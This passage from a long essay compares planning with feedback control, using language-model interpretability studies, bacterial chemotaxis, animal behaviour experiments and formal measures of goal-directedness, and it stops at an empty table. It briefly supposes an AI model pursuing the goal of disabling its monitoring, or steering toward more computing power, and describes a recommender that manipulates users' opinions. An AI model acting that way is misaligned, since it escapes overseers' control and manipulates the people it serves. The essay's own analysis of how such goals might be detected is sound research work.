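Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found a similar gap between what probes can decode and what models use. In the largest models of three families, probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break. Replacing the activity there with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme shifted the rhyme in up to 63% of samples in Google's Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in the largest Qwen and Llama models tested, which have 32 and 70 billion parameters. Changing the activity at the last word of the first line did shift the rhyme in those two models, which suggests that they keep drawing the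 rhyme information from that word.

Much of the disagreement comes from where researchers intervene. Maar and colleagues intervened at whichever position and layer worked best, and the last word of the first line worked in every model. Changing a model's representation of that word can change the rhyme even if the model has not chosen one yet, because the model may use that representation later. Their test with the first line deleted is better evidence of planning, since the intended rhyme can then come only from the words that remain.

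The experiments show that some language models prepare for a later word, and the effects tend to be stronger in larger models. None of the experiments shows a language model comparing complete alternatives. The models tested are all well behind the strongest ones of late 2026, so the results don't establish the limits of what current models do internally.

### When stored reactions run out

These studies support defining planning agency by mechanism, since stored reactions and deliberation can produce the same behaviour. They also suggest ways to tell the two apart.

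One test for planning is to give the system more time. Taufeeque and colleagues report that a Sokoban network's solve rate rises by 4.7% when it sees the first position ten times before it has to move. Bush and colleagues made their network wait for five steps and found that the plan decoded from it came to predict its later actions more accurately. Extra time would not change the output of the cold store's three rules.

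Another test is to change the situation, as the stronger cooling machine did. Bush and colleagues show examples of their network revising its plan when walls appear or disappear mid-level, a change that never happens in normal play.

Failing such a test doesn't rule out planning, because a learned planner has limits of its own. Taufeeque and colleagues' network learned on boards ten squares wide. Its method for building routes was general, but long routes were unstable, so it solved a level forty squares wide only after they multiplied the strength of the connections that extend its routes by 1.4.

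An evaluator who finds look-ahead in a network also has to check that it affects the network's behavior, since Leela's network often overrides it. A finding on one task may not carry over to another. Qwen-3's largest tested version plans ahead to choose "an" before "accountant" but barely plans a couplet, and Hanna and Ameisen think models acquire such abilities piecemeal, task by task. They suggest planning was rare partly because a language model in ordinary training always receives the correct preceding words, so it never has to finish a sentence it has started badly. Reinforcement learning makes a model continue from its own earlier choices, which may put more pressure on it to plan. If so, a model that improvises its rhymes may still plan on the tasks it practised by reinforcement learning.

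## Reflexes, habits and plans in living things

Biologists had to distinguish stored reactions from planning long before anyone trained a neural network. An animal that reaches food or escapes a predator may have predicted the result, or just repeated what worked last time. Bacteria show how much feedback can achieve without a nervous system, and experiments on rats can show whether an action depends on the outcome the rat expects.

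### How a bacterium climbs a gradient

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in a fairly straight line for about a second, tumbles on the spot for about a tenth of a second, then sets off in a more or less random direction. It can't aim at food, but it tumbles less often when the concentration of a nutrient is rising. Its runs toward food therefore last longer than its runs away from it, and over many runs the cell drifts toward higher concentrations.

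Receptors on the cell's surface control an enzyme whose activity, A, makes tumbling more likely. When nutrient molecules bind to the receptors, A falls. A protein called CheR adds small chemical tags to the receptors at a steady rate r, which raises A again, and another protein, CheB, removes tags at a rate proportional to A. If m is the number of tags, then

dm/dt = r − bA

where b depends on the amount of CheB. The number of tags stops changing only when A = r/b, and the nutrient concentration does not appear in that formula. After a sudden rise in nutrient, the cell therefore tumbles less for a while and then returns to its old rate, although the nutrient is still there. Biologists call this perfect adaptation. As Hamadeh, Roberts and colleagues (2011), in *Feedback Control Architecture and the Bacterial Chemotaxis Network*, explain, resetting its sensors in this way lets the cell notice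 changes against a wide range of backgrounds.

Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler proposed a model of this kind in 1997. They argued that adaptation would stay exact even if the amounts of the proteins varied, and two years later they tested this with Uri Alon and Michael Surette. The team engineered cells to make different amounts of CheR, over a roughly fiftyfold range, and measured tumbling before and after adding an attractant. The usual tumbling rate and the adaptation time both changed greatly, but the cells still returned almost exactly to their starting rate. This matches the equation, in which extra CheR moves the set point r/b but A still returns to it.

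In 2000, Tau-Mu Yi and colleagues showed that this adaptation is integral feedback. *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations of protein level* uses that result to design artificial circuits for cells. The tags are a running total of the difference between A and its set point, so they do the same job as the accumulated error S in the heated room.

The loop holds the tumbling signal steady, though, and not the supply of food. To see how the cell steers, recall that the room with accumulated error stayed 2 degrees too cold for as long as the weather kept getting colder. The bacterium makes use of the same lag. Let c be the logarithm of the nutrient concentration and a the gap between the enzyme's activity and its set point. In suitable units, a simplified cell obeys

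a = m − c, with dm/dt = −0.1a

and time in seconds. If c rises by 0.02 per second, a settles at −0.2, because only then does m rise as fast as c. If c falls at that rate, a settles at +0.2. The leftover error thus measures how fast conditions are improving or getting worse, and the cell tumbles accordingly. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* describes the loop as a differentiator combined with a filter that smooths out noise. The logarithm is there because, according to *Autonomous and Assisted Control for Synthetic Microbiology*, the cell responds to relative changes in concentration and not to absolute ones.

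Perfect adaptation only partly explains how the cell finds its way. Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014) point out in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis* that perfect adaptation guarantees a return to the resting state only when the input is constant, and a swimming cell keeps changing its own input by moving.

The cell's chemistry compares current conditions with those of a few seconds ago, but it doesn't compare one direction with another. If a U-shaped wall stood between the cell and richer food, the cell would get stuck in the dead end as the robot did, though random tumbles would sometimes carry it out.

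### Making the food unpleasant

A rat that presses a lever for food looks as if it is pressing in order to get the food. In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed a way to check, called the outcome devaluation test:

1. Train a hungry rat to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, let the rat eat the pellets and then make it ill with an injection of lithium chloride, so that it comes to dislike them. Give other rats the same injection at a different time from the pellets, so that they still like them.
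3. Put the rats back with the lever, but disconnect the food supply, and count how often each group presses.

The last step has to be run without food. If pellets still arrived, the rat could learn that pressing now produces something nasty, and it would press less whatever had driven its pressing before. Without pellets, the rat has never experienced a press followed by food it dislikes. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) explains that the rat can then press less only if it knows that pressing produces those pellets and uses their present value to decide whether to press.

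The test also separates prediction from simple feedback. The rat is still hungry, so a controller that pressed whenever the body was short of food would keep pressing. To stop, the rat has to combine two facts it learned separately. This is planning in its simplest form, with one action and one predicted outcome, and the test doesn't show whether the rat can plan several steps ahead.

Adams reported in 1982 that the result depends on the amount of training. Rats that had earned food with 100 presses pressed less after the pellets became unpleasant. Rats that had earned it with 500 presses pressed about as much as rats that still liked the pellets. Psychologists call this second kind of pressing a habit, meaning that the sight of the lever triggers it regardless of what pressing will produce. Before the pellets became unpleasant, an observer would have seen hungry rats pressing a lever for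 food in both groups.

### Why human habits are harder to produce

The effect of long training has proved hard to reproduce in people. When de Wit and colleagues wrote, only one experiment had found it. In that 2009 study by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues, 31 people pressed keys for snacks, then ate one of the snacks until they wanted no more of it. Those who had trained for three days were more likely to keep pressing for that snack than those who had trained for one.

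De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce such habits and failed every time. In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. One group had 6 training trials and the other 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, and the group with more training was no more likely than the other to keep pressing the pedal for that wrist.

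Their last experiment repeated Tricomi's with M&Ms and popcorn. The one-day group made about 2,100 presses on average during training and the three-day group about 11,400, but both groups reduced their pressing for the devalued snack equally. In another test, each picture that had signalled a snack appeared 27 times, for less than a second each time. Participants pressed about 22 times for the snack they still wanted and fewer than 3 times for the other.

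These results do not rule out habits in people. The participants kept making some presses for devalued snacks, and a diary study that de Wit and colleagues cite found that new habits took an average of 66 days to form, ranging from 18 to 254. Many of the human tasks also offered a choice between two responses, and rats trained with a choice remain sensitive to the outcome even after long training. Tricomi's participants lay in a noisy brain scanner, and stress may have weakened their deliberate control.

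A person might keep pressing after devaluation because the habit is strong, because deliberate control is weak, or because the experimenter has not really spoiled the reward. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, show that insufficient devaluation can make goal-directed actions look like habits. Someone who would still enjoy a few more M&Ms has a good reason to press. A clear drop in pressing is therefore stronger evidence for goal-directed control than continued pressing is against it.

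### Routes traced in the hippocampus

Devaluation shows that an action depends on its outcome, but not how the brain works this out. Recordings from the hippocampus, a brain structure that mammals use for memory and navigation, provide more evidence about that process. The hippocampus contains place cells, each most active when the animal is in a particular spot, so researchers can decode where the animal is by recording many of them at once.

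In 2007, Adam Johnson and David Redish recorded place cells while rats ran through a maze with T-shaped junctions. At a difficult junction, a rat often stops and looks one way and then the other, as if trying out each path in its head. While the rat paused, the position decoded from its place cells moved ahead of its body, first down one arm and then down the other, with each sweep taking a fraction of a second. In 2013, Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster found that before rats crossed an open arena to a remembered goal, their place cells fired in sequences that traced the path they were about to take.

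By the standards used for neural networks, this is evidence from decoding. It also hints at comparison, because the sweeps cover both alternatives, but it does not prove that the rat evaluates what lies at the end of each path and chooses accordingly. Mugan and MacIver (2019), in *Arbitrating between planning and habit in naturalistic environments*, cite experiments suggesting that the hippocampus works with the prefrontal cortex to sort through the options. In one, disrupting part of the prefrontal cortex altered the hippocampal sequences. A stronger test would insert a different route into the rat's neural activity and see whether the rat takes it, as researchers did with the Sokoban network.

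### When planning helps prey escape

Planning uses time and energy, so it should evolve only where its benefits outweigh those demands. In *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, Mugan and MacIver (2020) used simulations to look for conditions where this is true. A prey animal had to cross a 15-by-15 grid to reach safety, which took at least 14 moves. The predator was on average 1.5 times as fast as the prey. It chased the prey 75% of the time and moved at random otherwise.

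One version of the prey planned. Before each move it simulated up to 5,000 future states, enough to cover all its own options about six moves ahead, and took the move that seemed best. The other version acted from habit. It picked a route from a stock of routes on which the planner had survived, favouring those that had worked well before, and followed it to the end whatever the predator did. In Northwestern Engineering's *Hunting in Savanna-like Landscapes May Have Poured Jet Fuel on Brain Evolution* (2020), MacIver illustrates such inflexibility with the example of typing an old password for a while after changing it.

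In open space, which stood for open water, habit did about as well as planning because the successful routes were nearly all alike, keeping to the edges. Habit also did about as well as planning in very cluttered grids, where only one or two routes were possible. Planning did much better in grids between these extremes, where obstacles formed patches with open ground around them, as in a savanna. There the prey could hide, wait and double back, and the right move depended on where the predator was. Planning's advantage also depended on seeing far. When Mugan and MacIver let the planner see no more than five squares ahead in these patchy grids, it did no better than habit had done with unlimited sight.

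Prey didn't need to plan constantly, even in a savanna. In the 2019 version of the work, a mixed controller followed habit in enclosed places and started planning when it was about to move into the open. It followed habit 75% to 85% of the time, and its survival rate was only 9% lower than that of prey that planned at every step. Johnson and Redish's rats paused at a similar point, where a narrow path opened onto several others.

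Mugan and MacIver suggest that planning became worthwhile when animals moved from water to land about 380 million years ago and could see roughly a hundred times as far. Their simulations are weaker evidence for this than they may seem. The planning prey had a perfect map and an accurate model of the predator, which no real animal has, while the habitual prey couldn't respond to the predator after setting off. The simulations show that planning beats a fixed route in patchy terrain, but they did not test it against good reflexes, such as a feedback controller that keeps away from the predator or keeps an obstacle between them, which would be a tougher rival.

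In *Achieving mouse-level strategic evasion performance using real-time computational planning* (Espinosa, Wink and colleagues, 2022), two live mice crossed an arena 2.3 metres wide while a robot chased them and blew a puff of air at them if it got within 27.5 centimetres. The mice avoided the puff in 86% of 230 runs. In simulation, a standard planning program had to sample 175,000 branches of possible futures per decision to match them, far too many for the 150 milliseconds between moves. A program that considered only routes between useful places, such as the edges of obstacles, needed about 100. This makes it more plausible that a mouse could plan quickly enough, but it doesn't establish that the mice planned.

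Mice can choose a good detour with simpler methods. *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice* describes an arena in which the direct path to a shelter was a dead end and two side paths were open. After about ten minutes of exploring, mice frightened by a sound or a looming shadow took a side path in 82% of 61 trials, and headed for it from the start. The map-reading robot also avoided its dead end, but the mice chose according to the length of each path and its angle to the shelter, a rule that an animal can learn quickly and apply without imagining each journey.

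### Layers on top of a loop

The psychologist Michael Tomasello bases a general theory of agency on feedback control. In *Agency and Intentionality* (2025), he says that evolution can't prepare an organism for every situation it might meet, so it produces some organisms that pursue goals, decide how best to pursue them in the circumstances, and monitor whether their behaviour is working. A blog post about Tomasello's 2022 book, emptywheel's *free will agency and evolution* (2023), uses a thermostat to explain the basic organisation.

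Further layers of control then allow more kinds of choice. The typology that Tomasello, in *The Evolution of Agency*, proposes has four types:

- goal-directed agency in early vertebrates, which act toward a goal and stop when they reach it
- intentional agency in early mammals, which can also imagine possible actions and compare them before acting
- rational agency in early apes, which can also reflect on their own decisions and understand why things happen
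- shared agency in early humans, who can form joint goals and hold each other to them

Planning agency appears with the mammals, on top of an existing feedback organisation. The devaluation test fits this picture, since a trained rat can act either on a prediction or without one. The exact boundaries are less certain, because Mugan and MacIver name jumping spiders and cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, as the invertebrates with the best evidence of planning, and neither is on the line that led to mammals.

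*How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (Tomasello, 2025) recommends this series of architectures as a guide for AI research. Orange Pill Wiki's *Goal-Directed Agency* summarises its claim that a thermostat is closer to being an agent than a large language model is. The thermostat has a feedback loop, whereas the language model produces text only when someone prompts it.

*Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) similarly distinguishes a language model, which it treats as a world model with no connection to the world, from a thermostat, which has a sensor and a switch. It also credits the thermostat with a simple world model, which is generous given Levine's example of the miswired thermostat.

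Tomasello's ranking depends on using the closed loop as the test of agency. *The Embodied Hijack* instead uses the test of whether a system maintains itself and has a stake in its own survival. By that standard, thermostats and language models share the lowest level, bacteria are one level up, and mammals and birds that can plan are higher still. If the test were the ability to predict the results of different actions, language models would rank above both thermostats and bacteria.

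The claim about thermostats is reasonable for a language model on its own, but not for a language-model agent, which has a feedback loop. Orange Pill Wiki reports that Tomasello allows for this possibility. Because a short program is enough to supply the loop, the thermostat's advantage over a language model is a poor guide to what the model could do once someone has connected it to one.

### Planning as an extension of control

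The neuroscientists Paul Cisek and Giovanni Pezzulo also start from feedback, but they see planning as a gradual extension of it. In a 2016 paper, they described an animal's behaviour as a competition between the actions open to it at each moment, such as grasping a branch or jumping to the next one. The expected results of each action influence the competition, as do predictions about which new actions it would make possible. An animal might climb a tree with no fruit because it can reach a fruit tree from there. By repeating this step, an animal can pursue a distant goal while its older control loops handle the movements.

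In *Evolution of behavioural control from chordates to primates*, Cisek describes how the forebrain of early vertebrates learned to recognise situations, such as being hungry with food ahead. It then strengthened the older circuits for approach, or in danger those for avoidance, and these circuits controlled the body from moment to moment. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes the modern brain in the same way. Circuits in the spinal cord manage the muscles without any information about where the animal is going, while the cortex predicts what different actions would lead to and biases the circuits below. On this view, brains predict because prediction improves control, whereas developers train a language model to predict first and connect it to actions later.

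Tomasello and Cisek agree that the older control loops survive underneath planning. They disagree about whether planning is a new type of organisation or an extension of the old one, but for most purposes the two descriptions are compatible. Planning could have evolved by small additions to control loops and still give an animal an ability that no simple loop has. For example, a rat that stops pressing a lever for spoiled food is doing something a hunger-driven controller can't do.

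A more sceptical position is that "agency" adds nothing to the biology. *Biological agency*, a 2025 critique, argues that feedback mechanisms at many scales, evolved by natural selection, explain what the concept is meant to explain. It argues against the view that no mechanism or evolutionary history can account for agency. Tomasello and Cisek both offer mechanisms and a history, so the critique doesn't apply to most of what they say. The critique is right, though, that calling *E. coli* an agent adds nothing to the equation for its tags.

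### Deception by fireflies

Some animals deceive without any sign of a plan. In many North American fireflies of the genus *Photinus*, a male flashes as he flies, and a female of his species answers from the grass after a delay typical of that species. He then lands beside her. In 1965, the biologist James Lloyd described how females of another genus, *Photuris*, imitate that answer and eat the male when he arrives. Lloyd later found that a single female could imitate more than one species, changing her answer to suit the male's flashes.

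To do this, a female needs only a rule that links each pattern of flashes to the right delay. She doesn't need to know that the male expects a mate, or even that he will come closer. The rule varied among females, and over many generations those whose answers brought in more prey left more offspring. This selection worked as a search, and the rule stores its result, much as the painted arrows stored the result of the robot's search.

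The firefly deceives the male it eats if deception only requires sending a signal that leads another animal to act as if something false were true, and benefiting from its mistake. But if deception requires an intention to create a false belief, the flashes are not evidence of it.

The mechanism does affect what else the female can do. Suppose the males of one species became poisonous, and a *Photuris* female learned this from a meal she had not lured. She would stop answering that species if she answered flashes in order to get food, but if she followed a fixed rule, she would keep luring males she no longer wanted.

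Mice may provide an example of planning. *Catch me if you can* reports that free-living mice dodged other mice entering a chamber in ways that looked like intentional deception. The mouse already inside did not flee to the far wall or a corner, as it would have in an innate flight response. But ruling out known instincts leaves open the possibility that the mouse had learned a dodge that usually works. A more convincing test would be to make the dodge no longer get the mouse anything it wants, and see whether the mouse stops dodging before it has had a chance to learn from failure.

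## Tests that read goals off behaviour

An observer can predict from what a rat knows and wants that it will stop pressing a lever for pellets once it has come to dislike them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett built a general theory on predictions of this kind. In his view, a system has beliefs and goals if treating it as having them predicts its behaviour well, whatever mechanism produces that behaviour. Researchers have since worked out several mathematical versions of this idea, which give different results for the thermostat.

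### The intentional stance

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics and the thing's composition. A cook uses it to predict what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. The design stance assumes that the thing works as designed. Almost anyone can use it to predict when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether the clock runs on a spring or a battery, though the prediction may fail if something stops the clock from working as designed.

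The intentional stance treats an object as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For example, a chess computer will decline to capture a knight if it "knows" that it would eventually lose a rook by doing so. Dennett also applies the stance to the thermostat, which turns off the boiler when it "believes" that the room is warm enough, and to clams, apple trees and even lightning. In an autobiographical piece for Philosophy Now, he calls the chess computer a more interesting case than the thermostat.

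The theory counts something as a believer only if treating it as one yields many reliable predictions. But it sets no clear lower limit, and many philosophers thought that a theory that counted thermostats as believers was mistaken. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, suggested a limit called the unity condition, under which talk of goals is justified only if it brings together behaviour that no single rule linking a stimulus to a movement would cover. An animal that gets food in many ways, prompted by many different signs, meets this condition, but one that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical does not.

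The thermostat fails this kind of test because one rule covers everything it does. Bennett's *Folk-Psychological Explanations* describes a thermostat that closes its switch at 66 degrees Fahrenheit and opens it at 70. Anyone who knows this rule learns nothing more about the switch from hearing that the thermostat aims at 68.

### Is the goal or the rule simpler?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned a similar comparison into a calculation. They describe a "device" by a rule that maps its inputs to outputs, and an "agent" by a goal that its outputs serve. If both are equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a system is an agent:

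P(agent | behaviour) = G/(G + R)

G is the probability of the observed behaviour, averaged over all the goals under consideration, and R is the same average over all the rules. Simpler descriptions can get more weight in these averages. In the most general version, a description n bits long gets a weight of 2^−n.

Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case, because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the setting". If each description takes 20 bits and both predict every time the heater switches on or off, G and R are both about 2^−20, and the probability that the thermostat is an agent is one half. Watching it for another year would not change this, since the two descriptions would keep making the same predictions. The result does depend on the language the observer uses to describe the thermostat.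 If the goal took only 17 bits in some other notation, the probability would rise to 8/9.

AlphaGo is a much clearer case. The network that suggests its moves plays Go well even without the tree search. A mechanical description of this network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas its goal, to win at Go, can be stated in a few words. Orseau and colleagues conclude that there can be strong reason to take the intentional stance towards a system even if it only reacts.

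The goal is so short partly because the observer does the planning. They can predict a move from "win at Go" only by working out which moves lead to a win, and the length of the goal does not include that work. Orseau and colleagues noticed that this could make everything look like an agent in one version of their method, and they suggested a heavier penalty on long goals. The problem is limited when the rules can be any computer program, because one such program is a planner with the goal written into it. The goal's advantage can then never exceed the length of the planning program. In either version, a high probability of agency means that the system acts roughly as a planner with that goal would, and AlphaGo's network can do so whether or not it looks ahead internally.

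They ran the calculation on a triangle moving through a maze with four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the balloons, and the possible rules chose each step based on the previous step and what was directly in front of the triangle. A triangle that went straight to a balloon was almost certainly an agent. A triangle that took 66 steps to a balloon it could have reached in 36 was also almost certainly an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach and no simple rule predicted the route. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was a device, although a person might say it wanted to avoid walls.

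In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. Orseau and colleagues judged it an agent when their list of possible agents included ones that switch goals. Without those agents on the list, the rule fit the path better. The calculation can find only goals that the observer has included.

### Reversing the heater

A rock that is the right size to block a pipe stops water well without trying to. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, argue that the method of Orseau and colleagues could count such a rock as an agent because it considers only what a system actually does. They instead define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit meets this definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more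 sensitive to price. The rock does not meet it, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

For a thermostat, the obvious change is to reverse the heater, as in Levine's example of a thermostat wired to an air conditioner. The heated room followed dT/dt = 0.1(10 − T + u), and its controller set u = 4(20 − T). If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room by as much as it used to warm it, the sign of u changes:

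dT/dt = 0.1(10 − T − 4(20 − T)) = 0.1(3T − 70)

At 18 degrees this equals −1.6, so the room starts to lose 1.6 degrees an hour. As the room gets colder, the error grows and the controller increases the cooling. If the machine's maximum is 17 units, the room ends up at −7 degrees. The controller's policy has not changed, so by this definition the controller isn't an agent.

Kenton and colleagues add that the thermostat together with its designers does pass the test, because the designers would have wired the thermostat the other way round if they had known about the reversed heater.

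The same applies to most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The training process counts as an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment. The finished policy generally doesn't, because it is fixed and can't adapt if its actions start to have different effects. Kenton and colleagues think that a search for goal-directed behaviour should often include the process that created the system. One of their examples is a recommender system that chooses content to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of its users. An earlier analysis had concluded that this design creates no incentive to manipulate people's opinions. But if the user model is learned from past clicks, a change in how content affects opinions would change the model's predictions and therefore the recommender's policy. The whole system then influences opinions in a goal-directed way.

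### Frozen weights and changing conversations

Language models are a harder case because they can adapt without further training. A model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed during a conversation, but everything said so far is part of its input. Suppose a language-model agent controls a room's heating. It turns the heating on and reads that the room has become colder. If it then turns the heating off, has it changed its policy?

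The answer depends on what counts as one policy. If the policy covers whole conversations, nothing has changed, because the same fixed rule always mapped that sequence of readings to "off". If each command counts as a separate decision, the model has changed how it responds to a cold room after learning that its actions have a different effect, so it passes. Kenton and colleagues count decisions the second way for an imagined mouse that is placed in the same maze repeatedly and adapts its decisions to what happened on earlier runs. They also accept that what counts as a decision depends on which variables the modeller includes.

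For forecasting, the second kind is more useful, because an evaluator wants to know whether a system will find another way when its first attempt fails. A language model with frozen weights may therefore still pass the test. Responding to its own past is not enough for a system to pass. The controller that adds up its error also changes its output with experience, but if the heater is reversed, the growing total only makes it cool the room harder. An evaluator has to make the change and observe what the system does, and a model that copes with a reversed heater might still not cope with a broken one.

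The full method of Kenton and colleagues also separates what a system wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. In their example, a mouse on ice chooses left or right, slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and usually finds cheese on the right. If the ice changes so that it slips three times out of four, a mouse that has learned this will set off to the left to end up on the right. If the experimenter also makes the chance of getting cheese the same wherever the mouse ends up, a mouse that wants cheese will stop adapting to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

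### A score for goal-directedness

Kenton and colleagues' definition only sorts systems into agents and non-agents. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) proposed a measure of how goal-directed a system is, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). This is closer to Dennett's idea that a goal is real to the extent that it helps to predict behaviour.

To calculate it, one first picks a possible goal, written as a utility function. The next step is to model how systems pursuing that goal would behave at every level of skill, assuming as little else about them as possible. For a single decision, the model chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × the action's expected utility). When β is 0 the choice is completely random, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain. MEG then measures how much better the best-fitting model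 predicts the system than random guessing does:

MEG = max over β of E[Σ (log p_β(d | s) − log(1/n))]

The sum is over the system's decisions, s is what it observes, d is what it does, n is the number of options it had, and E is the average over its actual behaviour. Logarithms are natural. When there are several decisions, the model must also account for later ones. This form applies if the system can observe the whole state of its environment.

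Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and it can smell which side the cheese is on. If it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting model predicts that it will go toward the cheese with probability 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the highest possible score for a choice between two options.

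A thermostat can score as high as the perfect mouse. Suppose its goal is a temperature of 20 degrees, and the only best choice is to switch the heating on whenever the room is colder than that and off whenever it is warmer. Each decision then scores log 2, or 0.69. The maximum for a chess game in which the player makes 40 moves, each chosen from 35 options, is 40 × log 35, or about 142, which a player would reach by finding the only best move every time. The thermostat matches this after about 205 decisions, which takes 17 hours at one decision every five minutes.

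The mathematics behind this result is correct. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence that a system is pursuing a goal rather than acting at random, and 205 correct choices in a row are strong evidence. But the score doesn't measure how the system made those choices or how far ahead it had to look. Dividing the score by the number of decisions doesn't help, since a chess move scores more than a flick of the switch only because there are 35 options. A heating controller with 35 power settings that always chose the one best setting would get the same score per decision as the perfect chess player.

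The reversed heater shows how this measure differs from the previous one. A thermostat connected to it makes the worst possible choice every time, and MEG gives consistently worst choices the same score as consistently best ones. MacDermott and colleagues point out that neither is likely to be an accident, and they describe a variant that would make the score negative. With the heater disconnected, the thermostat scores 0, because a system can't be goal-directed toward something it can't affect.

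MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small simulated world where the player must reach a goal without falling off a cliff. An optimal player scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square, but only 16.8 when it covered three squares, because more ways of behaving would succeed. When the algorithm had to find the best-fitting goal itself, the scores stayed between 32 and 36. The player was heading for the nearest squares, so a narrower goal explained its behaviour better than the official one.

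The score depends heavily on which goals are tested. Any system that never acts at random gets the maximum score if the goal can be a function of its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it writes. A system can also get a misleadingly low score if nobody thinks to test its real goal. The score covers only the conditions in which the system was observed. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing those conditions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate true goals from ones that merely fit the observed behaviour.

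MEG can't always distinguish means from ends either. If a system can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, it scores at least as high for goals about tomorrow as for goals about next week. This makes long-term goals easier to detect, because an observer doesn't have to wait a week for evidence. But an observer who finds that a system is steering toward more computing power still won't know whether that is its final goal or a means to another.

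### Can anyone measure goals objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of this kind is objective. Some of their objections involve unusual cases. If there is no cheese in the maze, every route is equally good, and a mouse looking for cheese can't be distinguished from one wandering about. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, the mouse's choices don't show whether it wanted to get there. MEG gives a score of 0 in the first case, and arguably in the second. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest possible score there, so it doesn't show that the mouse has no goal.

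The objection is correct, but MacDermott and colleagues had already said that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. The obvious remedy is to put the mouse in a maze where its choices matter. The objection is more serious for AI systems that lack an ability now and may gain it later. A model with the goal of disabling its monitoring would get a low score until it became able to do so.

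Another objection concerns how finely to describe a goal. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry? Would it want the cheese if it could only eat it tomorrow? Rajcic and Søgaard think there is no general way to answer such questions and that more of them arise in realistic settings.

Experiments can answer many of these questions one at a time. In Powers's test, a candle under the sensor shows that the thermostat controls the sensor's reading and not the temperature of the room. An experimenter can similarly offer the mouse a different cheese, or feed it first. Some of the questions may have no answer, but the same is true of questions about people. Dennett imagines a customer who orders baked beans and is asked how many, though the customer never wanted a particular number. Forecasting a system's behaviour only requires the distinctions that would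 change what it does in the situations that matter.

Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that the standard method describes one agent in an environment with no other agents. If two mice compete for the cheese, what each should do depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. This limitation matters because AI systems deal with people and with each other. But it affects exact calculation more than tests like the reversed heater, because an evaluator can change the effect of an action in a simulation with several agents and observe what happens.

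Looking inside the system doesn't solve the problem, in their view, because the same goal can take many internal forms. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is good evidence against reading goals directly off the weights of unfamiliar networks, but it doesn't rule out finding goals in a network's activity as it runs. In the Sokoban networks, researchers found a plan in that activity, and when they changed it, the network followed the new plan.

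Their main conclusion is that measuring goal-directedness reveals a relation between a system and the framework someone uses to describe it. A mathematical result partly supports this. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, represent a goal and a set of beliefs together, as an imagined environment in which some event counts as success. They prove that every system acts optimally for at least one such combination, although the combination may be trivial. If a system never acts at random, its behaviour is the only optimal one for some combination. So having a description in terms of goals doesn't distinguish agents from other systems. McGregor and colleagues accept this. They study what it means to treat a system as if it were an agent, and leave open whether a true agent needs something more.

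Dennett would agree with much of this too. He wrote in *Intentional Systems* (1971) that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone's strategy for explaining and predicting it. But he also held that belief is perfectly objective, because whether the strategy works is a matter of fact. In the same way, a passenger walking down a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the track, and both can be measured. Two evaluators who agree on the possible goals, the variables and the conditions should get the same MEG score for the same system. Rajcic and Søgaard are willing to accept the measures as practical tools if researchers state these choices. A score reported without these choices could be mistaken for a fact about the system alone.

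### Controllers and planners

None of this shows whether the tests can distinguish a feedback controller from a planner. The reversed heater test comes closest, since an ordinary thermostat fails it, but a small addition would let the thermostat pass. Suppose an engineer adds the rule "if the room has been getting colder for an hour with the heating on, swap on and off". After the reversed heater has cooled the room for an hour, the rule swaps the settings and the cooling stops, though the machine can't warm the room. The thermostat has changed its policy because its actions had a different effect, without predicting or comparing anything.

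The table applies the three tests to this thermostat and three other systems. Some entries are estimates because nobody has run all the calculations.

| System | Orseau and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues | MacDermott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
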